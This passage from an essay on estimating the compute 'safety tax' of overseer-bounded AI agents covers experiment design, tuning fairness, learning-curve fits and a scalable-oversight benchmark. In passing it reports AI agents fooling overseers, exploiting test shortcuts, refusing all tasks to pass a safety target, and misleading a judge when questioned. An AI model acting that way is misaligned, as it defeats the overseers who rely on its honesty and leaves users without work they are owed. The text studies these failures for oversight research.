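The bounded half of this grid has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations and 192 training runs, and the baselines add 12 more runs. The overseers should differ widely in ability, because reliable oversight may require a lead of hundreds of Elo points. Some should be weaker than their agents, to test whether meeting the safety target requires a positive margin.

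The last step favours the bounded agent, because its best result is chosen from 64 combinations and the baseline's from only four, so luck is likely to improve the bounded agent's result more. The researchers should therefore use the grid to choose the best combination, then retrain that combination and the best baseline with new seeds to measure the tax.

This design combines two restrictions: the agent is smaller, and the overseer must endorse each change. To separate their effects, the researchers could reward some of the smaller agents for passing the visible tests and keep everything else the same. The difference in performance between the two groups would be the loss caused by the endorsement rule.

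### Making the comparison fair

Unequal tuning could easily produce a false tax or hide a real one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 methods of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Many had a reputation for being much faster than the standard method, but most of their advantage disappeared when every method was carefully tuned. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast. The methods' rankings also changed during training. Researchers could wrongly report a tax close to zero if they spent months tuning a bounded agent but took the baseline's settings from an old paper.

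Each bounded system has to meet the same safety target, as in Canale's protocol. Otherwise, a system could show a lower tax only because it is less safe. *Value Alignment Tax* warns that comparing methods that achieve different amounts of alignment can mislead, and divides each method's side effects by its gain on the target value. That correction works if side effects grow in proportion to the gain, but removing the last few failures may cause far more side effects than removing the first few, a problem that a fixed target avoids.

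The target should also limit how often an agent refuses ordinary tasks, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything. Checking whether an agent meets the target also requires enough test cases. If none of 300 accepted changes contains a security hole, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes, again with no security holes.

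The hidden tests keep an agent from getting credit for fooling its overseer, but they can be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audits tests of AI agents by checking whether a shortcut exists, whether the agent used it, and whether the score therefore overstates the agent's ability. An unnoticed shortcut would probably raise the baseline's score more, which would inflate the estimated tax. Faults can also lower scores. In one task, inconsistent instructions in the test's files could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. Researchers also need to subtract gains from forbidden methods, such as using nationality in the loan task.

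### Telling a ceiling from slow progress

The curves in the worked example have a form that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used to describe how performance grows during reinforcement learning:

R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (h/C)^k)

Here R₀ is the performance at the start, A is the ceiling, h is the compute at which the agent has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply it improves. Fitting this curve shows whether a restriction slows the agent's improvement, by changing h or k, or lowers its ceiling, A. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on graphics processors) and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

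Different training methods had different performance ceilings, and a method that led early could fall behind later. For example, allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the final result. A bounded agent could learn faster at first, because its overseer points out good first steps, and still have a lower ceiling. Stopping an experiment early would then give a negative estimate of the tax.

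Khatri and colleagues used three repeated runs to estimate an error margin of about 2 percentage points on the ceiling. If the same margin applied to the invented example, the bounded agent's ceiling would be between 74% and 78%. It still couldn't reach 80%, but the 263% tax at 75% would be doubtful because the agent might never reach 75%.

The fitted curve assumes a ceiling exists, however. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler law with no ceiling, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, fits about as well. Suppose the researchers in the example stopped the bounded agent at 150 units and fitted this simpler law to its results at 100 and 150 units. They would predict that the agent reaches 80% at about 380 units, a tax of 67%, but it never does.

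To claim that the bounded agent has reached a ceiling, researchers need to continue training until it levels off while the baseline is still improving. They also shouldn't extrapolate far. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning.

If each of the 204 runs took 4,000 GPU-hours, about as many as the shorter tests by Khatri and colleagues, the experiment would take about 816,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly twice what they used for their whole study, and it doesn't include the overseers or the tuning. Researchers with less compute could use one agent size and vary only the overseer, which would still show how the tax depends on the overseer's size and budget.

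### A cheaper test of the overseer

Before paying for any of this training, researchers could screen out weak methods of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an agent does with a judge by telling the truth. An agent argues for the right answer to a question, and the judge gives a probability, t, that this answer is right. In a separate run, the agent argues for a wrong answer and the judge gives it a probability, w. The *agent score difference* is

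log t − log w

If t is 0.8 and w is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A method with a difference near zero gives the agent no reason to be honest.

They argue that the judge's accuracy, the usual measure, can be misleading. A judge who believed everything would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models but would provide no oversight. The agent score difference would reveal such a judge, because an agent would score as well by lying as by telling the truth.

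Several methods were tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The reported score is twice t − w, so halving it gives the average difference in probability.

| How the judge decides | Average advantage of the truth |
|---|---|
| Hears two agents debate | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Hears no argument | 0.62 |
| Reads one agent's argument | 0.61 |
| Questions one agent | 0.14 to 0.18 |

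Letting the judge question a single agent did the most harm, apparently because the agent could use the conversation to mislead the judge. A developer might well have expected the questioning to help.

This benchmark takes far less compute than the full experiment because it trains no agents, and it works for many methods of oversight. It measures the incentive to tell the truth but not the compute tax. Debate might score best and still need too much compute, or teach an agent to avoid good answers that are hard to defend. The agents were also told to argue for a wrong answer, and might deceive more skilfully after training. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst case as well as the average, since a single piece of vulnerable code could cause a disaster.

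### What could make the estimate wrong

Capability has no single scale, so one experiment can give very different estimates of the tax. In one small model, Yuan found that accuracy on one task stayed within five points of its original level, while performance on another fell sharply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training behind InstructGPT improved results as much as multiplying compute by more than 3,900 when people rated how well it followed instructions, by more than 130 on a few standard tests, and not at all on many others. They consider the first figure too optimistic because the training aimed to improve exactly those ratings. An average over such results depends mostly on which tests the researchers chose. Measuring the tax in compute also leaves out calendar time, which Kokotajlo treats as date competitiveness, separate from cost and performance, so researchers should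 also report the lag in months.

Nobody knows what the best possible baseline is. When Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of prompting a model to reason step by step, they compared a small model with a much larger one that had trained on too little text for its size. This weakened the larger model and made the prompting look more valuable. A weak baseline would similarly make a bounded agent look better. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A change like that could remove most of the gap in the worked example, or double it, depending on which agent received it. Researchers should publish their training methods so that others can try to beat both agents.

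Methods also improve, so each estimate needs a date. Suppose that after a year the bounded system needs 90 units instead of 150 for the same performance, and the baseline needs 50 instead of 100. The bounded system now needs 40% fewer units, but its tax has risen from 50% to 80%. *Safety tax functions* proposes plotting the required spending on safety against a technology's capability. Some problems are like errors in transmitted data, for which engineers found a lasting solution with little overhead. Others are like computer security, where each advance creates new weaknesses. The essay suggests that the tax will peak at an intermediate level of capability, while safety research is still incomplete, and that the height of this peak matters most for whether people manage to pay it. Current models could be on either side of the peak when the tax is measured.

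The hardest problem is extrapolating to work that no human can check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks that need these methods of oversight. Sandwiching avoids this problem only when experts can grade the results. Within that range, researchers could sort tasks by how long an expert needs to check them and see whether the tax rises with checking time. They could also use tasks whose answers arrive later, such as whether anyone finds a security hole in a program within two years of its release. Nobody would have to judge the program correctly at release, but the estimate would be for agents that were two years old by the time the answer arrived.
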